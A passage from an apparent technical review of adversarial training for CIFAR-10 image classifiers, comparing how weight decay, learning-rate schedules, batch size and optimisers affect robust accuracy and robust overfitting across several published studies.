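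With extra data, the useful range of weight decay was narrower at the low end. Robust accuracy was 1.0 point lower at 1e-4 than at 5e-4, while 5e-4 and 1e-3 tied. The two sweeps also differ in batch size (128 without extra data, 1,024 with it) and number of updates (about 78,000 and 19,500), so the extra images are only one possible cause of the difference.

The result without extra data conflicts with Pang and colleagues' result. Raising weight decay from 1e-4 to 5e-4 gave Gowal and colleagues a gain of 0.08 points and Pang and colleagues a gain of 5.76. Most of the disagreement is at 1e-4, where Gowal and colleagues' smaller WRN-28-10 scored 50.72% and Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 only 46.43%. At 5e-4, the two groups' WRN-34-10 networks scored 51.18% and 52.19%.

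The schedule can hardly be the reason, because both groups held the learning rate at 0.1 until epoch 100, then cut it tenfold, and kept the best checkpoint. The six extra layers also seem an unlikely reason. Gowal and colleagues used Nesterov momentum, but it changed the AutoAttack result on Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 by only 0.3 points. Gowal and colleagues' figure for 1e-4 comes from the better of two models, whereas their figure for 5e-4 is an average of ten runs. Given the spread between their runs, this favors the 1e-4 result by about 0.13 points on average, so the true gain might be 0.2 points.

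The difference could also come from the software. Gowal and colleagues used JAX, and they acknowledge that their data preparation and network initialisation may differ slightly from earlier code. Programs can also scale weight decay differently. If one definition omits a factor of two, 1e-4 in one program could mean 2e-4 in another. But Pang and colleagues still found a gap of 3.5 points between 2e-4 and 5e-4, so this would explain less than half of the difference. Neither group ran an experiment that settles the question.

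Since 5e-4 was the best or equal best value in both sets of experiments, the conflict matters little for choosing a value, but it matters a good deal for the claim that weight decay affects robust accuracy about as much as published methods do. Training the baseline at 1e-4 gives a new method an advantage of almost six points in Pang and colleagues' set-up, but almost none in Gowal and colleagues'. Gowal and colleagues concluded from their sweep that an L2 penalty is an important part of adversarial training, but that finer tuning would improve robustness only to a limited extent.

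### Values far above 5e-4

Rice and colleagues tested larger weight decay values to see whether regularisation could prevent robust overfitting. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on their piecewise schedule with L2 penalties of 5e-4, 5e-3, 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, leaving bias terms and batch normalisation parameters unpenalised. The smallest of these values is the one Pang and colleagues found best, so the grid cannot show the gain from raising weight decay from 1e-4 or 2e-4 to 5e-4.

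With the penalty they judged best, robust error under PGD-10 was 46.4% at the best checkpoint and rose to 55.2% by the end of training. Early stopping alone did about as well, with 46.7% at the best checkpoint and 46.9% at the one chosen on validation images. The standard recipe in these experiments already includes a weight decay of 5e-4, so searching for a better penalty gained at most 0.3 points at the best checkpoint. Clean error differed more, at 14.9% for the best checkpoint with the penalty and 18.2% with early stopping alone.

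Very strong weight decay removed robust overfitting in the sense that training and test accuracy stayed close. It did so by preventing the network from fitting the training images well, and the final robust error was higher.

It is not clear which penalty was best, because the figure caption gives 5e-3 and the main text gives 5e-2. The later version, which Rice and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2020, still has both values in its text. It also still lists the difference between 55.2 and 46.4 as 55.2 instead of 8.8. An appendix table in the earlier version gives the difference as 8.8, which fits a final error of 55.2%, but it lists the final error as 51.4%.

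Of the two values, 5e-3 is more plausible. With learning rate 0.1 and momentum 0.9, a weight decay of 5e-2 acting alone would halve the weights every 14 steps, and 5e-3 would do so every 140 steps, or about three times per epoch. Even 5e-3 fits the other evidence poorly. Gowal and colleagues lost 3.2 points with it. A penalty ten times the usual strength also ought to reduce robust overfitting, but the loss of 8.8 points from best to final checkpoint is slightly larger than the 8.2 points in Rice and colleagues' main run at 5e-4. The sweep is good evidence that no penalty on this coarse grid did clearly better than early stopping, but it is weak evidence about the best value of $\lambda$.

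### Activation functions that needed less decay

The best weight decay may also depend on the network's activation function. Pang and colleagues compared eight activation functions on a ResNet-18. For four of them (ELU, CELU, SELU and Tanh), a weight decay of 5e-4 gave much worse results, so they used 5e-5 instead. They do not report the figures at 5e-4.

| Activation function | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 |
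|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 5e-4 | 82.80 | 54.30 |
| ReLU | 5e-4 | 82.52 | 53.58 |
| Leaky ReLU | 5e-4 | 82.11 | 53.25 |
| GELU | 5e-4 | 80.42 | 52.21 |
| ELU | 5e-5 | 82.17 | 52.08 |
| CELU | 5e-5 | 81.37 | 51.37 |
| SELU | 5e-5 | 78.88 | 49.53 |
| Tanh | 5e-5 | 80.13 | 49.12 |

The four activation functions trained with the lower weight decay take the last four places. Pang and colleagues inferred that functions that never return a negative value, such as ReLU and Softplus, work better for robust networks on CIFAR-10. But the comparison also changes weight decay, which is ten times lower for half of the functions, and it includes only two values. Some of the four might do better at 1e-4 or 2e-4.

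Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks at their default weight decay of 5e-4 and got a robust accuracy of 49.20% with ELU and 50.80% with ReLU. ELU did worse but did not collapse, so the intolerance of this weight decay that Pang and colleagues saw in ELU may depend on the network or the code. A study that fixes weight decay at 5e-4 to make comparisons fair can still disadvantage a design that needs a different value.

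### Noise, seeds and the choice of checkpoint

Run-to-run noise is too small to explain most of these effects. Gowal and colleagues trained their baseline WRN-28-10 ten times and obtained a robust accuracy of 50.80% with a spread of 0.23 points, or 58.41% with a spread of 0.25 points when they used extra data. If the spread is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points. Pang and colleagues' gains of 3.5 to 5.8 points for PGD-AT under AutoAttack are then more than ten times this noise. Their gains for TRADES are at least six times the noise, and those for FastAT and FreeAT are three to four times. Gowal and colleagues' gain of 0.08 points from raising weight decay from 1e-4 to 5e-4 is much smaller than the noise.

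Clean accuracy was much noisier in the same ten runs, with a spread of 1.20 points without extra data. Most of the clean differences between 1e-4 and 5e-4 in these experiments are smaller than that, including the 0.95-point gain for TRADES that Pang and colleagues describe as about one point. Their five-seed runs of TRADES varied by at most 0.24 points, so the noise in clean accuracy seems to depend on the set-up.

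These noise estimates all come from runs with a weight decay of 5e-4. Only Du and colleagues report repeating every setting with several seeds, and they give no spread for their sweep. Networks trained with lower weight decay overfit sooner and might vary more from run to run, but the ten-run and five-run repetitions did not include them.

| Study | Runs per setting | How the checkpoint was chosen | Attack for the reported results |
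|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | One, apparently; five for TRADES at 5e-4 on WRN-34-10 | Highest PGD-10 accuracy, with no validation set named | PGD-10 and AutoAttack |
| Du and colleagues | Three, averaged | One epoch after the first cut, which agreed with 1,000 held-out images | PGD-20 |
| Gowal and colleagues | Two, keeping the better; ten at 5e-4 | Highest PGD-40 accuracy on 1,024 held-out images | Parts of AutoAttack, plus MultiTargeted |
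| Rice and colleagues | One, apparently | Lowest robust error on the test set | PGD-10 |

In Rice and colleagues' L2 sweep, the 0.4-point spread for the final model covers the last five epochs of one run, so it doesn't measure variation between seeds. They chose their best checkpoints on the test set, except where they used validation images to stop early. Pang and colleagues probably chose on test data too, since they cite Rice and colleagues for the practice and mention no held-out images in their set-up. The resulting bias was only 0.2 points in Rice and colleagues' check, and most of it cancels in a comparison of two weight decay values whose checkpoints were chosen the same way.

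For a WRN-34-10 trained using PGD-AT with a weight decay of 5e-4, Gowal and colleagues and Pang and colleagues report robust accuracies 1.0 point apart, which is several times the spread between seeds. Their estimates of the gain from raising weight decay from 1e-4 to 5e-4 differ by more than five points. Running more seeds in one code base would not reduce these differences between laboratories. A direct test would be to train the same network at both values in both groups' code.

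## Experiments that change only the learning-rate schedule

The weight decay sweeps mostly used one type of schedule, a long phase at a learning rate of 0.1 followed by a tenfold cut. Other experiments fix weight decay, usually at 5e-4, and change the schedule. Their results depend on which checkpoint the researchers report, because the schedule largely determines when robust overfitting starts and how long it lasts. Two schedules with almost equal robust accuracy at their best checkpoints can differ by more than six points at the end of training.

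### Robust overfitting under the piecewise schedule

Rice and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT and their 200-epoch piecewise schedule. Robust error under PGD-10 was lowest, at 43.2%, shortly after the first learning-rate cut, but averaged 51.4% over the last five epochs. Clean error fell slightly in the meantime, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so monitoring clean accuracy would not have revealed the loss of robustness.

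They found the same pattern on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes) and ImageNet (much larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The perturbation limit was 8/255, except on ImageNet, where it was 4/255.

| Dataset | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
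| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

Robust overfitting can occur without a cut in the learning rate. The SVHN run started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, and its robust error began to rise before the first cut. On ImageNet, Rice and colleagues took a released ResNet-50 and kept training it at 0.001, and its robust error rose gradually without a further cut. They infer that overfitting begins once the rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN run was below it from the start. The ImageNet results are much noisier than the others. Robust error had a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs, and the 62.7% figure is the lowest point of a jagged curve.

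Robust overfitting was milder on the three smaller datasets when the perturbation limit applied to the overall size of the change (its L2 norm) instead of to each pixel. Under the L2 limit, robust error on CIFAR-10 rose from 28.4% to 31.1%.

Rice and colleagues ran TRADES with a PreActResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet, training each on TRADES's own schedule (100 epochs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 75 and 90) and on the 200-epoch schedule. Three of the four runs overfitted. The smaller network on the short schedule did not, probably because training stopped before robust error had time to rise. The longer schedule still gave a slightly better best checkpoint, so the short schedule avoided overfitting in the smaller network without making it more robust.

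### Smoother schedules

If robust overfitting follows a sudden cut in the learning rate, a gentler reduction might prevent it. Rice and colleagues tested this on a PreActResNet-18 with piecewise, cosine and cyclic schedules and two others. One, "multiple decay", starts at 0.1 and lowers the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs, for 500 epochs in all. The other holds the rate at 0.1 for 100 epochs, lowers it linearly to 0.01 over the next 50, and keeps it there for 50 more.

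None of the four alternatives matched the piecewise schedule at the best checkpoint. When the learning rate is cut suddenly, robust error drops sharply and then starts to rise. The smoother schedules spread this drop over many epochs, and overfitting set in before robust error fell as low. Most of them had their best checkpoint well before the end of training. The exception was the cyclic schedule, whose best checkpoint came near the end of the phase in which the learning rate falls. Extending the cyclic schedule from 200 to 300 epochs made both its best and final checkpoints worse.

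Rice and colleagues published this comparison as learning curves, without a number for each schedule, so it establishes the order of the schedules better than the gaps between them. The schedules also differ in the total amount of weight decay they apply, which grows with the sum of the learning rates. That sum is about 13 for the linear schedule, 27.5 for multiple decay, and 10.5 for the piecewise schedule. Some of the smoother schedules might do better with a smaller weight decay, which Rice and colleagues did not test here.

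### Tuning the piecewise schedule

Rice and colleagues then varied three parts of the piecewise schedule one at a time: the epoch of the first cut, the learning rate before it and the learning rate after it. They left out the second cut and the 50 epochs that follow it because most of the overfitting comes soon after the first cut. The table gives the lowest robust error that each PreActResNet-18 reached.

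| Change from the base schedule | Robust error, best checkpoint |
|---|---|
| None (0.1, cut to 0.01 at epoch 100) | 46.7 |
| Cut at epoch 60 | 47.4 |
| Cut at epoch 70 | 47.3 |
| Cut at epoch 80 | 46.9 |
| Cut at epoch 90 | 47.3 |
| Starting rate 0.06 | 47.4 |
| Starting rate 0.08 | 46.7 |
| Starting rate 0.3 | 48.7 |
| Starting rate 0.5 | 51.0 |
| Rate after the cut 0.006 | 46.0 |
| Rate after the cut 0.008 | 46.1 |
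| Rate after the cut 0.03 | 47.8 |
| Rate after the cut 0.05 | 49.3 |

Moving the learning-rate cut anywhere between epochs 60 and 100 changed the best checkpoint's robust error by at most 0.7 points. The learning rates before and after the cut had a larger effect, but only when they were too high. A starting rate of 0.5 raised robust error by 4.3 points, and a cut that only halved the rate, to 0.05, raised it by 2.6. The high starting rate also makes weight decay's pull on the weights five times as strong, which may explain part of the increase.

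The only improvement came from cutting the learning rate further, to 0.006 or 0.008. Rice and colleagues report a gain of 0.5 points, but their numbers give 0.7. That is not much larger than the expected variation between two single runs, and they picked the result from twelve variants scored on the test set. The gain does fit a trend, though, because robust error falls steadily as the rate after the cut is lowered from 0.05 to 0.006. None of the changes removed robust overfitting.

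The 21 recipes that Pang and colleagues collected first cut the learning rate at widely different points in training. Given these results, most of this variation probably matters little for a method that reports its best checkpoint. But few of those methods stopped training early, and the number of epochs after the first cut can matter a great deal for a method that reports its final checkpoint.

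Pang and colleagues also tested a warmup, in which the learning rate rises linearly from zero to 0.1 over the first epochs, because a rising phase is part of the cyclic schedule that had worked well in fast adversarial training. On a ResNet-18 with their 110-epoch piecewise schedule, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.51% without warmup and 48.26%, 48.12% and 48.37% with warmups of 10, 15 and 20 epochs. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.21 points of its value without warmup. The three robust accuracies with warmup are slightly lower, but the differences are close to the noise between seeds. The rising phase seems to contribute little by itself, at least for PGD-AT.

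### Cyclic schedules in single-step training

The cyclic schedule became standard in single-step adversarial training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) introduced FastAT, which uses a single attack step of size 10/255, known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). An epoch of FastAT takes about as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training.

Their cyclic schedule peaked halfway through training, and for each training method they set the peak as high as they could without making the training loss diverge. They then trained networks for different numbers of epochs and measured each final network's robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. FGSM training reached 45% in 15 epochs, which took about six minutes. PGD-7 training needed only 10 epochs to reach 45% but took 17 minutes. FreeAT, with eight passes over each batch, needed 80 epochs,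 equivalent to ten separate passes through the data.

These runs are much shorter than the roughly 200 epochs of Mądry and colleagues' original recipe, which reached a similar robust accuracy. But Wong and colleagues did not train the same network on a different schedule, so their results do not separate the effect of the cyclic schedule from the effects of the network and the stronger weight decay.

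The last checkpoint of a cyclic run may be good because the learning rate is low only briefly. In a 50-epoch cyclic run with a maximum learning rate of 0.2, the rate is below 0.01 only for the last epoch or two, whereas in the 200-epoch piecewise run it is at or below 0.01 for 100 epochs. If robust overfitting develops mainly at low learning rates, it has little time to develop in the cyclic run.

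Rice and colleagues tried piecewise and cyclic schedules with FGSM training on a PreActResNet-18. With the 200-epoch piecewise schedule, robust error was 53.7% at the best checkpoint and 59.8% at the end. A 50-epoch cyclic run with a maximum learning rate of 0.2 ended at 53.2%, which is only 0.5 points better than the piecewise run's best checkpoint but 6.6 points better than its final one.

However, Rice and colleagues found that the final network underperformed with too few epochs and that robust overfitting returned with too many. Choosing the length of a cyclic run therefore serves the same purpose as choosing a checkpoint in a piecewise run, but it takes more compute, because each candidate length needs its own training run, while a single run provides every checkpoint. Choosing the length by test accuracy also introduces the same bias. The 53.2% came from a length that they found to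 work well, so it is probably slightly optimistic.

Single-step training can also fail through catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. Wong and colleagues noted that some schedules and epoch counts make this more likely. Rice and colleagues encountered it in their FGSM run with a piecewise schedule, where the recommended step size of 10/255 eventually led to a collapse and they had to reduce it to 7/255. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) reports that with a cyclic schedule the last checkpoint was almost as good as the best, and concludes that such a schedule can prevent catastrophic overfitting in fast methods.

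That conclusion is too general. Wong and colleagues' own runs used a cyclic schedule, and two of them ended with a robust accuracy of 0.00%. One started the attack from the unaltered image instead of a random point, and the other used a step of 16/255. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM for 100 epochs on a one-cycle schedule, in which the learning rate rises and falls once. All three seeds collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, long before the final decline in the learning rate could have helped. In one run, robust accuracy on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch.

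Pan's set-up comes from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which compares more than twenty methods on one schedule, with three seeds each. Random starts reduced the problem but did not remove it. Wong and colleagues' method averaged 43.09% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points between seeds. N-FGSM, which draws its random start from a wider range, averaged 47.77% with a standard deviation of 0.41. Because Pan and Yao held the schedule fixed, their results don't show whether another schedule would have been safer, but they do show that a one-cycle schedule is not sufficient to prevent the problem.

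The benchmark also shows that the choice of checkpoint can hide a collapse in robust accuracy. Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. The checkpoints selected for plain FGSM scored 37.28% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of only 0.30, so the method looks stable but mediocre. The final networks probably had robust accuracy close to zero, given the collapses that Pan saw in the same set-up.

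### One-cycle schedules in multi-step training

For PGD-AT, the choice of checkpoint can reverse the ranking of two schedules. Liu (2023), in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with the usual piecewise schedule and with a one-cycle schedule that peaks at 0.2. Liu also replaced the cross-entropy loss with two kinds of square loss. The original kind measures the distance between the network's class probabilities and the correct answer. The rescaled kind works directly on the scores that the network assigns to the classes:

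$$L = k\,(s_{\text{correct}} - M)^2 + \sum_{j \ne \text{correct}} s_j^2$$

This loss pulls the score of the correct class towards a chosen constant $M$ and the other scores towards zero. The constant $k$ sets the importance of the correct class. Cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps decreasing as the correct class's lead grows. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Loss | Piecewise, best | Piecewise, final | One-cycle, final |
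|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 47.88 | 41.07 | 45.19 |
| Square loss | 48.43 | 44.73 | 48.04 |
| Rescaled square loss | 45.49 | 41.97 | 48.59 |

With cross-entropy, the final one-cycle network is 4.1 points better than the final piecewise network but 2.7 points worse than the best piecewise checkpoint. With the square loss, the final one-cycle network is 3.3 points better than the final piecewise network and only 0.4 points worse than the best piecewise checkpoint. Liu does not report the best one-cycle checkpoints in this comparison. With cross-entropy, the test loss still rose late in the one-cycle run, so an earlier checkpoint might have narrowed the 2.7-point gap.

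In the rescaled row, the schedules differ in the size of the learning rate as well as in shape. Training diverged on the piecewise schedule at the usual starting rate of 0.1, so Liu started that run at 0.001. The one-cycle run peaked at a rate 200 times higher. Its 6.6-point advantage at the end of training may therefore be due more to its higher learning rate than to the smooth decline of that rate.

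Liu concluded that PGD-AT needs both the one-cycle schedule and a square loss to converge well, and that changing the schedule alone does not eliminate robust overfitting. Adding random erasing, which blanks out part of each training image, gave a recipe that scored 50.61% at both its best and final checkpoints. Liu compares it with TE, which penalises departures from a network's earlier predictions and scored 50.59% at its best checkpoint and 49.62% at its final one.

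Schedules thus usually differ much less in robust accuracy at their best checkpoints than at their final ones, but some differences remain. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD-AT on the 100-epoch one-cycle schedule reached only 44.33% under AutoAttack, even with the best checkpoint selected on held-out images. Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% with the same type of network on their piecewise schedule. The two set-ups also differ in label smoothing and code, but the gap agrees with Rice and colleagues' observation that smoother schedules have worse best checkpoints.

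Weight averaging closed this gap in the benchmark. With averaging, PGD-AT reached 50.49% robust accuracy on the same one-cycle schedule, a gain of 6.2 points, while clean accuracy fell from 85.35% to 82.36%. On a piecewise schedule and a larger network, Wang and colleagues gained only 0.7 points from averaging at the best checkpoint. The gains may differ because averaging and a sudden learning-rate cut have similar effects. Pan and Yao's average, which mainly covers the last 2,000 updates (about five epochs), smooths out the jitter that a high learning rate causes, and a tenfold cut reduces the same jitter directly. If this explanation is right, the ranking of schedules at the best checkpoint depends on whether the recipe averages the weights.

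### Fixes for robust overfitting and the schedules behind them

Some methods aim to reduce robust overfitting under any schedule. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which gives more weight in the loss to images that PGD can push across a decision boundary in few steps. The paper compares GAIRAT with PGD-AT on a PreActResNet-18 over 200 epochs, using four learning-rate schedules. GAIRAT trained the same way as PGD-AT for the first 100 epochs, then began reweighting the images. It reduced robust overfitting and lowered robust error against PGD-20 with all four schedules.

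The schedule comparison used only PGD-20, so it is weak evidence that GAIRAT makes the choice of schedule less important. In the paper's WRN-32-10 results, PGD-AT's accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 51.96% at the best checkpoint to 46.73% at the last, a drop of 5.2 points, while GAIRAT's fell from 57.81% to 53.76%, a drop of 4.1. Under a stronger attack with 40 steps and five random starts, PGD-AT lost 5.2 points and GAIRAT 5.3, so GAIRAT no longer had the smaller drop. The paper also acknowledges that the Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximises a different loss, reduced both methods to around 40% in its ResNet-18 experiments.

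Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, attributed robust overfitting to the time that training spends at each learning rate. They adversarially fine-tuned one pre-trained PreActResNet-18 with six step schedules, which all halved the learning rate at each step and differed only in the number of epochs between steps. With longer plateaus, the network became more robust on the training images, but its clean and robust accuracy on the test images fell. As in Rice and colleagues' experiments, more time fitting the perturbed training images made the final network worse. But a longer plateau also delays every later cut, so Jeddi and colleagues' experiment does not separate the effect of time spent at each rate from the effect of when the rate falls.

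This result led Jeddi and colleagues to a two-stage method. They first trained a network on clean images, then fine-tuned it on PGD examples for only ten epochs with the Adam optimiser. The learning rate started low, rose smoothly and then fell quickly, effectively a very short one-cycle schedule. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-10 reached 88.15% clean accuracy and 51.7% under PGD-20. They compared this with 87.25% and 45.84% for PGD-AT on a WRN-32-10.

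The 45.84% baseline makes the recipe look better than it is. It is essentially Mądry and colleagues' original result, from a network trained with weak weight decay and no early stopping. Rice and colleagues' WRN-28-10, the same type of network, reached 56.8% robust accuracy under PGD-10 at its best checkpoint and ended at 48.6%. Fine-tuning therefore beats a fully overfitted PGD-AT network by about three points and falls about five points short of an early-stopped one, although the two attacks differ slightly. On CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned WRN-28-10 reached 23.29%, again between Rice and colleagues' best (28.1%) and final (21.4%) checkpoints, though their network was much smaller.

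The time saved is also smaller than the headline tenfold reduction unless a suitable pre-trained network is already available. Jeddi and colleagues report 486 minutes for fine-tuning and 5,418 for PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. The 486 minutes evidently exclude the first stage, ordinary training, which they put at about 750 minutes for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100. Including that stage brings the total to roughly 1,200 minutes, about a quarter of the time for PGD-AT.

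## Experiments that change several settings together

Pang and colleagues varied weight decay on one schedule, and Rice and colleagues varied the schedule at one weight decay. Neither kind of experiment can show whether the best weight decay depends on the schedule. If it does, a weight-decay sweep on a single schedule partly measures how well each value suits that schedule. The few experiments that change two or more settings together suggest that weight decay and the schedule interact, and that batch size and the optimiser interact with both.

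### An earlier learning-rate cut for weaker weight decay

In Pang and colleagues' runs on a WRN-34-10, networks with a weight decay of 1e-4 or 2e-4 began to overfit well before the learning-rate cut at epoch 100, so the schedule may have favoured 5e-4. They retrained the two networks with cuts at epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting set in. The retrained networks matched the clean accuracy of the one trained at 5e-4 but still had lower robust accuracy, so earlier overfitting does not explain the whole advantage of 5e-4.

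Overfitting may explain part of the gap. Pang and colleagues published the control with early learning-rate cuts only as learning curves, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. The early cuts also reduced the total effect of weight decay. With them, the learning rates add up to about 4.1 over the epochs, against 10.06 on the original schedule. The total pull of weight decay was therefore about 12 times weaker at 1e-4 than in the 5e-4 run, and 6 times weaker at 2e-4, although the values of $\lambda$ differ only by factors of 5 and 2.5. If a network needs a long period of strong decay to become robust, the early cuts put these runs at a further disadvantage. A run at 2e-4 with a learning rate of 0.25 would have tested this, because it has the same product of learning rate and weight decay as 0.1 with 5e-4, but Pang and colleagues did not try one.

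*What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) reports a similar link in ordinary training. In its search over schedules, the best ones reduced the learning rate later when weight decay was stronger, both for image classification on CIFAR-10 and for a language model. The search scored schedules by training error, so overfitting cannot explain this. The best time to reduce the learning rate may therefore depend on weight decay even when generalisation is not a factor.

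### Batch size

Batch size changes the number of updates per epoch, and so how many times weight decay is applied. Pang and colleagues trained networks for 110 epochs with four batch sizes. In one set of runs they kept the initial learning rate at 0.1, and in the other they scaled it in proportion to batch size, from 0.05 at 64 images to 0.4 at 512. The table gives accuracy under PGD-10.

| Batch size | ResNet-18, rate 0.1 | ResNet-18, scaled rate | WRN-34-10, rate 0.1 | WRN-34-10, scaled rate |
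|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 51.31 | 52.48 | 54.69 | 54.86 |
| 128 | 53.58 | 53.58 | 56.60 | 56.60 |
| 256 | 52.20 | 52.52 | 52.90 | 56.09 |
| 512 | 50.69 | 53.36 | 50.17 | 55.49 |

On the WRN-34-10, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 at a fixed learning rate lowered robust accuracy by 6.4 points. Scaling the learning rate recovered 5.3 of them. Clean accuracy stayed between 85.9% and 86.5% for all batch sizes of 128 or more.

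The loss from larger batches at a fixed learning rate looks much like the effect of weaker weight decay. With 512 images per batch, an epoch has 98 updates instead of 391, so weight decay alone shrinks the weights by about 5% per epoch instead of 18%. A weight decay of 1.25e-4 with 128 images per batch would shrink them by the same amount. Likewise, 256 images per batch correspond to a weight decay of 2.5e-4. Pang and colleagues did not train at these two values, but linear interpolation between neighbouring points in their weight decay sweep gives 50.1% and 52.8%, close to the 50.17% and 52.90% they measured with batches of 512 and 256.

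Such close agreement must be partly luck, given the noise between runs, and the explanation does not account for every result. With 64 images per batch, scaling the learning rate should have restored weight decay's usual effect and the usual robust accuracy, but the WRN-34-10 scored about 1.8 points below its result at 128 with or without scaling. On the ResNet-18, scaling the rate hardly helped at 256. Larger batches also make the gradient less noisy and, at a fixed learning rate, slow the loss's effect on the weights as much as they slow weight decay's.

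Gowal and colleagues found that changing the batch size had almost no effect on robust accuracy. They used a learning rate of 0.1 for batches of 128 and 256, 0.2 for 512 and 0.4 for 1,024, so weight decay shrank the weights of a WRN-28-10 half as much per epoch at 256 as at 128. Robust accuracy was 50.80% at 128, 50.74% at 256, 51.68% at 512 and 50.60% at 1,024. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the same change from 128 to 256 lowered robust accuracy by 3.7 points, although they measured it with the weaker PGD-10 attack.

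The two groups disagreed about batch size in the same way they disagreed about weight decay. Whatever makes one set-up sensitive to weight decay probably makes it sensitive to batch size too.

### Optimisers

Pang and colleagues also compared optimisers on their default schedule. One variant, gradient centralisation, subtracts the mean from each gradient before the update.

| Optimiser | Initial learning rate | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack |
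|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.1 | 82.52 | 48.51 | 86.07 | 52.19 |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 0.1 | 82.83 | 48.22 | 86.80 | 51.93 |
| SGD with gradient centralisation | 0.1 | 82.77 | 48.33 | 86.70 | 51.75 |
| Adam | 0.0001 | 83.20 | 44.04 | 81.00 | 46.52 |
| AdamW | 0.0001 | 81.68 | 42.39 | 80.72 | 45.79 |

The versions of SGD are within half a point of each other in AutoAttack accuracy, while Adam and AdamW are 4.5 to 6.4 points behind SGD with plain momentum. Pang and colleagues tried only one learning rate each for Adam and AdamW, so these results do not show that either is worse when tuned.

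AdamW may also have had almost no weight decay. Pang and colleagues list a different learning rate for it but no different weight decay. If they kept their default of 5e-4, AdamW shrank the weights by only $0.0001 \times 0.0005 = 5 \times 10^{-8}$ per step, or 0.2% over the first 100 epochs. SGD at its usual settings shrinks them 10,000 times faster. When Gowal and colleagues removed weight decay from a WRN-28-10, they lost 5.1 points of robust accuracy and 6.2 of clean accuracy. AdamW trailed SGD on the WRN-34-10 by 6.4 points of robust accuracy and 5.4 of clean accuracy, so weight decay could explain much of the difference between the optimisers.

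An older comparison had similar results, but with a smaller gap for Adam. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) scores each adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. SGD with momentum scored 0.26, plain SGD 0.24, Adam 0.23, and RMSprop and Adagrad both 0.22. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, SGD with momentum had a robust accuracy of 45% and RMSprop 34%.

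Adam's deficit can shrink or grow with details of the update. *AdamP* (2020) introduced a variant of Adam that limits how much momentum increases the size of the weights. In adversarial training of a Wide ResNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the variant raised robust accuracy from Adam's 56.58% to 66.28%, and clean accuracy from 80.12% to 89.85%. Both optimisers used a learning rate of 0.01, ten times Adam's usual default and 100 times the rate in Pang and colleagues' test. Adam was probably far from its best there too, so the ten-point gain is weak evidence of how the variant would compare with a tuned Adam. Neither test varied the learning rate.

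The best schedule can also depend on the optimiser. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) tested AdamW and SGD, each with a cyclic and a piecewise schedule, and found that the cyclic schedule worked better for AdamW and the piecewise schedule for SGD.

### Adaptive weight decay

A fixed weight decay gives a pull that depends only on the size of the weights, while the pull of the loss changes throughout training. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, which Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani published at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, adjusts $\lambda$ at every step to keep the two in proportion. Take one step of gradient descent without momentum:

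$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma \nabla L(\theta_t) - \gamma \lambda\, \theta_t$$

The loss contributes $\nabla L(\theta_t)$ and weight decay contributes $\lambda\theta_t$. The method fixes the ratio of their sizes at a chosen number $\rho$ (Ghiasi and colleagues write $\lambda_{awd}$) and solves for $\lambda$:

$$\rho = \frac{\|\lambda\, \theta_t\|}{\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \lambda_t = \rho\,\frac{\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|}{\|\theta_t\|}$$

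Both norms cover the whole network, so every weight gets the same $\lambda_t$. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. It perturbs the images with PGD and computes the cross-entropy loss on them.
2. It computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, without any penalty term.
3. It calculates $\lambda_t$ from the norms of the gradient and the weights.
4. It smooths the result slightly, as $\bar\lambda_t = 0.1\,\bar\lambda_{t-1} + 0.9\,\lambda_t$, starting from $\bar\lambda_0 = 0$.
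5. It updates the weights with $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma(\nabla L + \bar\lambda_t\,\theta)$.

The algorithm does not differentiate through $\lambda_t$, so the extra computation is negligible. With $\rho = 0.022$ and a weight norm of 7.1, as in the best CIFAR-10 network, a gradient of norm 0.16 gives a weight decay of 5e-4, and a gradient of norm 1 gives 3.1e-3.

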